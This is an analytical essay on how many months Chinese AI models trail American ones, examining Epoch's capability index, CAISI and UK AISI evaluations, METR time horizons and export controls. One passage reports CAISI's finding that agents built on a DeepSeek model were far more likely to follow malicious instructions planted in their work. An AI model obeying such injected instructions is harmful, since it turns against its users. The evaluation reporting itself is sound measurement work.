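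DeepSeek released V4 eight days later. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), two fellows put the American lead at about seven months. Chris McGuire noted that, by DeepSeek's own account, V4's reasoning and agentic abilities were comparable to those of American models released about half a year earlier. Jessica Brandt found V4 consistent with previous estimates. Their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be, because both were repeating an existing figure. Seven months is also the average lag on Epoch AI's index. In June, David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, gave a range of six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

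The gaps on Epoch's index averaged seven months but ranged from four to 14, so "steady" can only mean that the lag has stayed within that wide range.

The AI Futures Project also predicted a steady lag, because it expected the two countries' shares of the world's compute to hold. By its estimates, Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025, and the export controls had raised their costs by around 60%. If American companies paid the price without that increase, Chinese companies were buying roughly 16% as much compute (0.25 ÷ 1.6). That is a little less than the 20% implied by the group's estimate of the chips each side already had, so the imbalance would persist or grow slightly.

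Yao's remark about copying suggests another reason for a steady lag. Chinese teams may need the same few months to work out what the leader has done, however fast it moves. DeepSeek's researchers wrote in December about a gap in performance, which widens when the leader speeds up, so they could have been right even if the lag in months hadn't grown.

### Is the lag growing?

The most plausible reason for the lag to grow is the one in AI 2027, where the company with the better models uses them to improve faster. This is why McGuire thinks the gap "may also be widening". He cites large gains in two models announced in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But a jump by the leader increases the lag only if the follower then takes longer than before to catch up. Kimi K3 arrived less than three months later and was at least as close to the best public models as V4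 had been.

Anthropic's May policy paper, *2028* (2026), adds that more compute lets a company run more experiments and so find better algorithms. It cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and only 2% in 2027. Anthropic thinks America might be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

That longer lead depends on US policy. Anthropic put the current lead at several months or more. In its two scenarios, America pulls away if the government tightens its chip controls and disrupts distillation, while Chinese companies catch up and may overtake American ones if it does neither. Anthropic and the AI Futures Project both argue that compute gives America the advantage, but both expected China to close the gap if policy didn't change.

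Policy changed on November 19, 2026, with a new Commerce Department rule that requires licenses for Chinese companies to use large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centers. A week later, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported on the effects at two companies, citing unnamed people familiar with them. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to take a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, and the new rule could delay the model until early 2027 or later.

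Longer intervals between releases increase a company's lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier as the last. Suppose a Chinese company is three months behind when it releases a model, and the leader improves steadily. With six months between releases, the company will be nine months behind just before its next release and six months behind on average. With a year between releases, the average rises to nine months and the peak to 15. China's overall lag would grow by less, because other Chinese companies release models in the meantime.

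These delays are the best recent evidence for a growing lag, but most of that evidence is about the future. Moonshot's estimate assumes that it loses all of its overseas compute. Z.ai's delay has already happened, but the company released GLM-5.4 three days before the article appeared. That model is about a quarter the size planned for GLM-5.5, and Z.ai says it performs as well as models with two to three trillion parameters.

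The nine-month figure appeared in the press the next day. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, an analysis for the technology site Tom's Hardware, Ahmed (2026) attributes the danger to export controls, China's still-maturing chips and the crackdown on distillation. The headline gives the figure as "by up to nine months", without a forecaster or method. The figure is a warning about how far behind China might fall, so it doesn't measure where China stood in November. A nine-month lag would also be well within the range Epoch AI has already recorded.

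Sentinel, a forecasting group, put a 73% chance on China having a model that scores at least 160 on Epoch's index by March 2027. The group treats that score as the level of Anthropic's Fable 5, which came out in June 2026. Its forecasters therefore thought China would probably match Fable 5 within about nine months, with roughly one chance in four that it would take longer.

### What the speakers stand to gain

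Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and campaigns for tighter export controls. It can use almost any finding about the lag to support them, citing a growing lead as evidence that the controls work and a shrinking one as evidence that they have loopholes. In May it argued that the controls had worked and could produce a much longer lead. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that by July it was calling for tighter controls because Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through distillation. Readers therefore can't correct for Anthropic's interest by adding or subtracting a few months. Its estimate of the current lead deserves little suspicion, since it is vague and agrees with estimates from people who don't sell AI. Its claims about what produced the lead and what would extend it deserve more. The same applies to McGuire, who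 wants Washington to close the loopholes and thinks this would give America a lead of years.

Chinese developers risk losing customers to American models when they admit that they are behind, and Zhipu had only just sold shares to the public when Tang spoke. Lin said that speakers at such events weren't supposed to pour cold water on everything. Their admissions therefore deserve more trust than a company's boasts about a new release. But blaming a shortage of compute is much less risky for them, and it helps companies that want Washington to let them buy chips or investors to pay for more. The moderator ended the panel by appealing for more capital and computing power. Lin may well be right about compute, and Chan's spending figures support him, but his opinion about the cause is weaker evidence than his admission that China is behind.

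The AI Futures Project doesn't sell models or chips and would prefer a treaty to a race, but it has an interest in defending its published forecast.

The unnamed sources in the Business Times article are the hardest to judge. People close to Chinese companies might exaggerate the damage to get the rule relaxed, or play it down to reassure investors. But their predictions will be easy to check. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, so its next major model is due around January 2027 if it keeps to its usual schedule.

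## How a capability gap is turned into months

In the days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, estimates of China's lag ran from about six weeks to most of a year. Part of that spread came from how the lag was calculated rather than from disagreement about the models. Testers can observe only scores and release dates. To convert these into months, they put many test results on one scale, find when the leader was last at the follower's present level, and count the time since then. Each step involves choices, and a reasonable change to one of them can shift the estimate by two or three months.

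### Putting the tests on one scale

A single test is useful only for a while, because nearly every model fails it when it is new and nearly every model passes it a few months or years later. Models released far apart may therefore have no informative test in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI builds from 41 tests, compares such models by linking them through the tests they share with other models. If models A and B took one test, and B and C took another, Epoch can use B's two results to help estimate how much harder the second test is, and so compare A with C.

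Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the statistics. Every AI model has a capability *C*, and every test has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The predicted score is

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

The function σ draws an S-shaped curve between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. With a slope of 0.1 per ECI point, a model scores 73% if it is 10 points above the difficulty, 88% if it is 20 points above, and 98% if it is 40 points above. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, and left out any model with fewer than four results.

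Only differences matter in this formula, so the numbers on the scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but that doesn't mean GPT-5 is 15% more capable. The fit doesn't use release dates, so the steady rise of the best scores over time is a result of the fit, not an assumption.

The scale is least certain at the top, where the leading Chinese and American models are. Few models do well on the newest tests, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard those tests are.

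### Finding the date

To measure China's lag, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score on each day and calculates how long ago the leading American model was at the same level. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. By this measure, the lag averaged seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. It peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4, released in March 2023. By December 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April.

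Epoch AI has also measured how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In October 2025, it estimated an average lag of 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. It found a lag of four months for January 1 to May 28, 2026.

Comparing these figures with the seven months doesn't show that China nearly halved its lag, because the open-weight figures include American models. In the summer of 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was about level with the best closed model, while the Chinese models were well behind. The open-weight analyses also treat a model as having caught up when statistical noise could explain the remaining difference, which is a looser standard than a fixed allowance of one point.

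The ECI scores that Epoch AI used in September 2026 include Kimi K3 and allow a more direct check. The table lists each American model that set a record between September 2024 and March 2026, with the first Chinese model to score at least as high. It does not account for noise in the scores.

| American record | Released | ECI | First Chinese model to reach it | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
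| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, July 2025 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, July 2025 | 3.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 9.4 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.5 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 8.0 |
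| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | Qwen3.7-Max, May 2026 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | None by mid-August 2026 | More than 5 |

The ten completed lags average 6.5 months and show no clear trend. The longest is for o3, and the recent ones are shorter than that but no shorter than the earliest. The average leaves out lags that haven't ended. No Chinese model in the September data had matched GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro or Claude Fable 5, and the average will rise if China takes unusually long to match one of them. On this evidence, the lag has been fairly steady since late 2024, at somewhere between four and nine months.

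### Where Kimi K3 falls

K3 scored 157.3, between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. No leading American model had exactly that score, so the lag depends on which of the two it is measured from. K3 came out 5.3 months after GPT-5.3 Codex and 4.4 months after GPT-5.4 Pro. In July, scaling01 gave the same two figures as a range, using a preliminary score of 155.5. Progress comes in jumps, so a method that uses the later model's release date will always give a shorter lag than one that uses the earlier model's.

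Another way to avoid choosing is to draw a smooth trend line through each country's record models and measure the horizontal distance between the lines. scaling01 prefers this method, and got 6.1 months. It reduces the effect of lucky release dates, but if K3 was the start of a faster Chinese trend, including the older models would make that hard to see. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that K3's preliminary score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. The score has since gone up by almost two points, so K3 may have been slightly ahead of the trend.

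All of these measure how long ago America was where China is now. scaling01 also estimated when China will reach where America is now, using Claude Mythos Preview as the target. Anthropic announced that model in April 2026, and scaling01 estimated its score at 161 points. The Chinese trend line reaches that score in March 2027, a lag of 11 months, with a 90% range of about 9 to 14. The table will record this kind of lag for Mythos Preview once a Chinese model matches it. It matters more to a government that wants to know how long an advantage will last, but the 11-month figure is a forecast that depends on an estimated score for Mythos Preview and on Chinese companies keeping to their past pace.

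None of these numbers is very precise. Epoch AI's 90% interval for K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. At the bottom of that interval, K3 would have been more than seven months behind, and at the top it could have been less than three. Scores also change later, because Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever new results come in. Between December 2025 and September 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose from 144.6 to 146.5, although the model had not changed.

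The September data end with models from mid-August, so they exclude DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and the American releases of the autumn. Epoch AI's trend line, extended to early December 2026, puts the American frontier at about 169, with a 90% prediction interval of 165 to 175. A Chinese model released then would need a score of about 162 to be six months behind the line. K3, at 157, would be nine or ten months behind, counting from the release of the models it once ranked between.

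### Eight points can be seven months or four

Epoch AI's 2026 open-weight analysis reports a lag of four months and an average gap of 8 ECI points, and the two don't seem to match. The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) came out. At that rate, 8 points is 0.57 years of progress, or about seven months.

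Most of the difference comes from how Epoch AI handles noise. It draws random samples from the benchmark scores, refits the index on each sample, and compares the open model with each past leader. If the open model wins in at least 5% of the samples, Epoch AI counts it as having plausibly caught up. When it instead requires the open model's score to be higher than the past leader's, the average lag rises from four months to six.

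A small allowance can move the date by months, as in the case of Kimi K2.6. In the data for that analysis, K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on April 20, 2026. The American leader last scored less than that in November 2025, just before Gemini 3 Pro came out, so K2.6 was five months behind. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 2.6 points more than K2.6. If K2.6 also counts as level with GPT-5.2 Pro in the samples, the date moves to February 5, 2026, when GPT-5.3 Codex took the lead, and the lag falls to less than two and a half months.

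The remaining one-month difference, between six and seven months, is probably because the frontier advances in jumps. Epoch AI counts from the most recent date that qualifies, which is always the day before a stronger model came out, whereas dividing the gap by the pace assumes steady progress.

Six or seven months is the better central estimate. Under the 5% rule, a follower gets credit for every leader it might have equaled but never loses credit for a leader it only seems to have beaten. Four months is therefore close to the shortest lag consistent with the data. It is a sensible estimate for someone worried about underestimating open models, but it's easy to misread as the most likely figure.

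### The same lag can be a larger gap

Before reasoning models, the best ECI score rose by about 6 points a year, so a seven-month lag meant a gap of 6 × 7/12, or 3.5 points. At 14 points a year, the same seven-month lag means a gap of about 8 points, more than twice as large.

Actual releases show the same thing. When DeepSeek-V3.2 came out in December 2025, it was 6.6 points below the American leader and about eight months behind the American models nearest to its score. Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, was 8.2 points below the leader but only five to six months behind. The gap had grown in points while shrinking in months.

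The size of the acceleration depends on the date chosen for the break in the trend. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI put the break in April 2024 and found that progress was 90% faster afterward, so a lag of the same number of months would span almost twice as many points as before.

Months are the right unit for measuring who is gaining, but points better reflect what the leader can do with its advantage. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of task a model could complete. By that rule, a seven-month lead at the old pace let the leader's models handle tasks about 1.6 times as long as the follower's, compared with about three times as long at the new pace. AI 2027 relies on a much larger version of the same effect when it treats two or three months of lag as equivalent to years of ordinary research.

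### Ratings and percentages

The lag looks much shorter on the Artificial Analysis index. scaling01 calculated that K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on it, or 2.9 months using trend lines. This index is also a composite of many tests, but its makers choose the weights by hand, and agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the total. The ECI gives more weight to hard tests that separate strong models. scaling01 treats the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness, which seems fair. A company picking a model for routine programming could reasonably consider K3 about six weeks behind. The ECI is the better guide to the kind of general ability that AI 2027 is about.

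The Arena's ratings start from an arbitrary zero. If the site added 1,000 points to every rating, no vote would change, but Stanford's 2.7% lead for the top American model would shrink to 1.6%. A better measure is the lead in points, about 40, divided by the pace of improvement. The top rating rose from just over 1,300 in May 2023 to about 1,500 in March 2026, or roughly 6 points a month, so a 40-point lead is about seven months. That estimate is rough because it uses an average over almost three years, but the gap that Stanford's report called "effectively closed" may be no smaller in months than the one on Epoch AI's index.

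Percentage-point gaps on ordinary tests shrink as models approach the maximum score, even when the difference in capability stays the same. If two models are 8 ECI points apart and the leader scores 50% on the earlier test with a slope of 0.1, the follower scores 31%, a gap of 19 percentage points. On an easier test with the same slope, where the leader scores 98%, the follower scores 96%, a gap of 2 points. An index that keeps old tests will therefore tend to show the follower catching up, even if both models improve at the same rate. This may partly explain the fall in Bloomberg Intelligence's percentages.

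### How long a task the models can complete

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses a more tangible measure. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in programming, records how long they take, and then gives the same tasks to a model. The model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it is expected to complete half the time.

In June 2025, METR published results for six DeepSeek and Qwen models after running each one eight times on 131 tasks. The best, DeepSeek's R1 update of May 2025, had a time horizon of 31 minutes. That falls between the 29 minutes of the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 39 minutes of OpenAI's o1, which METR dates to December 2024. DeepSeek was therefore about six or seven months behind, close to the average lag on Epoch AI's index at the time. Qwen2.5-72B, from September 2024, had a time horizon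 of 5 minutes, slightly shorter than that of the original GPT-4 from a year and a half earlier.

METR's interval for the R1 update's time horizon runs from 13 to 64 minutes, which corresponds to a lag of anywhere from about six weeks to a year. DeepSeek's lag is longer if the model has to be more reliable. At an 80% success rate, its time horizon was under 4 minutes, shorter than that of o1-preview from September 2024, which implies a lag of at least eight and a half months. METR may have underestimated the Chinese models, because it spent only about a day getting the best performance out of each one, less than it had spent on some earlier models.

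METR's measurements are of little use for the models that matter most to the argument about 2026. The update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* runs to May 2026 but lists no Chinese model after Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. METR says that it can't test everything, and that because its tasks are private, it can test an open model only after finding a company that runs it reliably and doesn't keep the data. It also warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Even if METR tested K3 now, the strongest American models might be too good for the test to show how far ahead they are.

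### Contamination, uneven skills and cost

A model can do well on a test because its training data contained the questions (contamination) or because its developers tuned it for that kind of question. Either way, its score overstates what it can do elsewhere. All companies have reasons to do this, and it distorts the lag only if some do it more than others. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because developers of open-weight models work harder at the public ones. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight. At 14 points a year, each unearned point takes a little under a month off the measured lag, so 3 extra points would make a lag of seven and a half months look like five. Mowshowitz likewise thought K3 did better on benchmarks than in practical use. Nobody has reliably measured this bias, but it probably makes China's lag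 look shorter than it is.

Uneven skills are harder to correct for, because the ECI reduces each model to one number. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that capability isn't really a single quantity. They found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on a test of repairing software and worse on one involving images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* scores each model on four separate abilities instead. K3 writes excellent code for AI chips but is weaker at mathematics, so an average lag of about five months is accurate for neither skill. Because its makers need the coding skill more, K3's overall score may understate how useful it is to them.

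The indexes also don't account for the cost of getting a result. A forum post, *louismegatron's shortform*, uses METR's older data to argue that Chinese models can match the best Western ones by trying each task twice, and that this is still cheaper. If a model succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, at least one of *n* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model that succeeds 40% of the time would therefore succeed at least once in two attempts 64% of the time.

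The formula's weak point is its assumption that attempts are independent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, its overall success rate is 50%, and the formula gives 75% after a second attempt. But a second attempt helps only with the mixed third, so the real figure is about 58%. Somebody also has to recognize which attempt worked. That's easy when a program can check the answer, but it can be most of the work in research.

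Low prices can mislead too. Axios reported that K3 cost 40% less than Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which helps explain why customers liked it. But scaling01 notes that K3 needs more text than American models to reason to an answer, which uses up some of the saving. In AI 2027, the compute needed per task affects how many AI researchers DeepCent can run at once. If DeepCent's model matched OpenBrain's ECI score but needed twice the compute, DeepCent could run only half as many AI researchers on the same chips, even though the ECI would show no lag.

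### The scenario's six months

AI 2027 has DeepCent about six months behind in mid-2026. From June through August of that year, the best Chinese model on the ECI was first Qwen3.7-Max and then Kimi K3. Its lag, averaged over the days in that period, was 5.7 months counting from the date American models passed its score, and 6.6 months counting from the release of the American model scoring just below it. The gap in points is also consistent with a lag of about six months. Six months at 14 points a year is 7 points, and the American lead was 8.9 points just before K3's release and 5.2 just after.

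Individual judgments at the time were mostly a little lower, since they were made after K3's release. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, Nathan Lambert thought the lag had fallen from 6–9 months to 3–5. Mowshowitz put it at four months or more, with a median guess of six. Only the Artificial Analysis index gives a clearly different result, and by that measure the scenario overstated China's lag by at least three months.

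The scenario's one piece of evidence, the footnote about o1 and R1, also holds up. On Epoch AI's scale, R1 scored 3 points below o1. A Chinese model came within a point of o1 after five months and passed it after seven.

Six months was therefore a good forecast for released models, and better than readers could expect from the little evidence the scenario gave for it. It describes the lag of China's best model, whichever company makes it. DeepSeek, the obvious real counterpart to DeepCent, released V4 Pro in April 2026, more than eight months after GPT-5, but it still scored slightly lower. China's lag stayed at six months because Alibaba and Moonshot did better.

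## The US government's tests of Chinese models

In the spring of 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that Chinese AI was eight months behind American AI. Stanford put the gap at 2.7% that same spring. CAISI is a small office within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It runs Chinese models on its own cloud servers instead of relying on developers' scores, and it keeps some of its tests secret. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate China's frontier models and publish the results.

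### The 2025 evaluations

The center's first report on DeepSeek, published on September 30, 2025, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the three, on almost every test. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. The center also found DeepSeek's models easier to manipulate. Agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those running on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. The announcement did not include an estimate of the lag in months.

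In December CAISI reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. That summary is a little harsh, since K2 Thinking gained 14 percentage points on one cybersecurity test, CVE-Bench, and about 7 on each of two mathematics tests, though it gained nothing on another cybersecurity test, Cybench. Chinese models were already about level with American ones in mathematics and far behind in hacking. K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 by 93.1% to 91.8% on one of the mathematics tests, but it solved 40% of the Cybench tasks, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%.

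### DeepSeek V4 Pro

The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on May 1, 2026, was the first to estimate the lag. CAISI (2026) tested the model on nine benchmarks in five fields. The table also shows how Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did on the same tests two months later.

| Field | Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 39% |
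| Software | PortBench (private) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 42% |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% | 75% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% | Not reported |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 75% |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% | 91% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% | 99% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% | 96% |
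| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% | 98% |
| All five | Rating | 1260 | 999 | 800 | Not reported |

CTF-Archive-Diamond contains 285 difficult hacking puzzles. In PortBench, which the center wrote and has not released, a model rewrites a program in another programming language, and hidden tests measure how much of the new version works. The ARC Prize Foundation owns the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and only a few outside parties may have seen the set used here. The mathematics problems come from high school competitions.

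The center combined these scores into one rating using item response theory, a method borrowed from exam scoring. It works much like Epoch AI's index, but it fits individual questions instead of whole test scores and has no slopes, so the center assumes that every question separates strong models from weak ones equally well. A model with ability *θ* answers a question of difficulty *δ* correctly with probability σ(*θ* − *δ*), where σ is the same S-shaped function as before. The center weights the five fields equally, and the tests within each field equally.

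The center then rates ability on a scale like the one used for chess. In May it said that 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, and in July that 400 points multiply them by ten. Both descriptions fit a scale on which a lead of *d* points multiplies the odds by 10^(*d*/400). GPT-5.5 led V4 Pro by 460 points, which multiplies the odds by about 14. If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time, and if V4 Pro solves it one time in ten, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 61% of the time. Differences in scores on whole tests are smaller because many questions are easy for both models or too hard for both.

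The center estimates the lag in months by plotting each model's rating against its release date and drawing a straight trend line through each country's record-setting models. The American line runs about eight months ahead of the Chinese one. Matching V4 Pro to the nearest American model gives the same lag, since it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

The American frontier rose by roughly 460 points in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or more than 50 points a month, so the 28-point margin of error on V4 Pro's rating equals only about two weeks of progress. The choice of tests affects the estimated lag far more. CAISI found that on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. DeepSeek's own estimate of three to six months fell between that lag and the one CAISI measured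 with its own tests.

The eight-month lag is an average over very different fields. With the fields weighted equally, V4 Pro's average score was 20 percentage points below GPT-5.5's. Cybersecurity accounts for 39% of that gap, abstract reasoning for 33% and software for about 20%. Science and mathematics together account for less than 8%, and V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests. One cybersecurity test counts for a fifth of the rating, and the center estimated V4 Pro's score on it from a sample of the puzzles.

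The eight-month estimate may also reflect DeepSeek's lag rather than China's. V4 Pro was the best Chinese model the center had evaluated, but Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 four days earlier, and Epoch AI rates K2.6 higher. Epoch's index also puts V4 Pro slightly below GPT-5, so Epoch's shorter estimate of China's lag is partly due to other companies' models.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

GLM-5.2 came out on June 16, 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and similar in cybersecurity to Opus 4.6, from February. That makes the lag six months overall and four in cybersecurity. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but it did much worse on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

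Some of the improvement from an eight-month lag for V4 Pro to a six-month lag for GLM-5.2 probably comes from a change in the center's tests. The center added ExploitBench, a second cybersecurity benchmark, and its results no longer included ARC-AGI-2, which had accounted for a third of V4 Pro's shortfall. GLM-5.2 scored within 3 points of V4 Pro on seven of the eight tests given to both, and it did slightly worse on PortBench.

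The center tested Kimi K3, the strongest Chinese model of the summer, only in cybersecurity. It worked with Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and K3's hosting arrangements limited them to a few tests. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives no overall rating and no lag in months.

ExploitBench tests models on 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, with partial credit for each step toward a working attack. K3 scored 32%. It never reached the final step, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated break-in to a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while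 the two most reliable closed models had completed it six and seven times.

Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, compared K3's 32.2% on ExploitBench with an average of 76.2% for the top American models, which the testers did not name. The lag may not be long despite the large gap in scores. K3 did better than GLM-5.2, which was about level with Opus 4.6 from February. It did worse than GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, both announced in April, which had scored 41% and 57% on ExploitBench in CAISI's earlier assessment. American models therefore seem to have passed K3's level between February and April, three to five months before K3 came out. This estimate is rough because it depends mostly on one test, and GLM-5.2's score on that test was 21% in one report and 24% in the next.

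### The critics

The harshest criticism came from Hartford, who called the first DeepSeek report "a political hit piece disguised as science" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. Hartford makes open models, including an uncensored one called Dolphin. Much of the essay attacks the report's security warnings, but several of the essay's complaints also apply to the measured lag.

One objection is that outsiders can't reproduce a result from a secret test. That is true, so readers have to trust that PortBench is fair. But secrecy keeps the questions out of training data and stops developers from tuning their models for the test. This may have mattered in the V4 Pro results, where GPT-5.5 led by 7 points on the public software test and by 34 on PortBench, the private one. The difference doesn't prove that DeepSeek had trained on the public test, because PortBench may simply be harder.

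The gap is also large outside CAISI's private tests. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by more than 30 points on both ARC-AGI-2, which belongs to an independent foundation, and CTF-Archive, which is public. CAISI also committed to its set of tests before it had the results, which guards against picking the ones that make a Chinese model look bad. It could still have chosen fields in which it expected America to be strong, and a different weighting of those fields would give a different lag. A weighting that mostly counted mathematics would show almost no gap.

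Hartford also objected that the center had left out other open models, such as Meta's Llama and those of the French company Mistral. The center did include the open-weight gpt-oss, which V3.1 beat on six of the eight tests in CAISI's December table, so China was probably ahead among open models. But the lag behind the frontier has to be measured against the best American models, whether or not they are open. Leaving out Google is a more serious omission by that standard, and none of its models appear in any of the center's published score tables. Including one could have raised the American frontier but not lowered it.

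The September report found that one American model was on average 35% cheaper to use than V3.1 for similar performance. The center compares the total cost of finishing a task, which depends on how much text a model needs as well as the price per token. Hartford dismissed the finding as a claim about the price per token with no method behind it. For V4 Pro, the center published the prices it used and its rule for choosing an American model for comparison. The rule excluded models that were much weaker or cost much more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, and its costs ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher.

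That rule still favors America, because it compares V4 Pro with the American model that is hardest to undercut. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared it with Opus 4.5, which was about as good at short hacking tasks. On tasks that both models solved every time, the paper put the cost at $12.50 for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for V4 Pro. The estimate of eight months leaves out cost, so neither comparison affects it.

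The complaint about motive is harder to answer. When the first report came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." The center has since become CAISSI, whose duties include assessing "adversary" systems and helping ensure American dominance of international standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page. Still, not all of its findings support Lutnick's claim. It reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American rival on most tests, and that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in the world. The British institute also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the institute's own hacking tasks.

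### Large or widening

The center's results show a large gap, but they don't show that the lag is growing. In May it wrote that the American frontier "tends to lead" by about eight months, which describes a steady lead. In cybersecurity, the field where China is weakest, the lag seems to have shrunk. AISI found that leading open-weight models released between January and September 2025 trailed closed ones by six to ten months, while V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 trailed by four to seven.

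Four of the tests used for V4 Pro also appear in the 2025 results, which allows a cruder check. The best American model's lead over the best DeepSeek model, in percentage points, fell on all four. But all four tests are public, and scores on three are now close to the maximum, where differences shrink anyway. The American model's odds of success went from 1.7 times DeepSeek's to 1.5 times on SWE-bench Verified, and from 1.7 times to about 2.3 times on GPQA, which is too mixed to count as a trend.

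The gap in rating points widened in the spring because American companies released stronger models. V4 Pro was 199 points behind Opus 4.6, which came out in February, and 460 behind GPT-5.5, which came out in April. To keep the lag at eight months, a Chinese company would have to match GPT-5.5 by about the end of December 2026. AISI warned that its figures could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the jumps in hacking ability that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had made.

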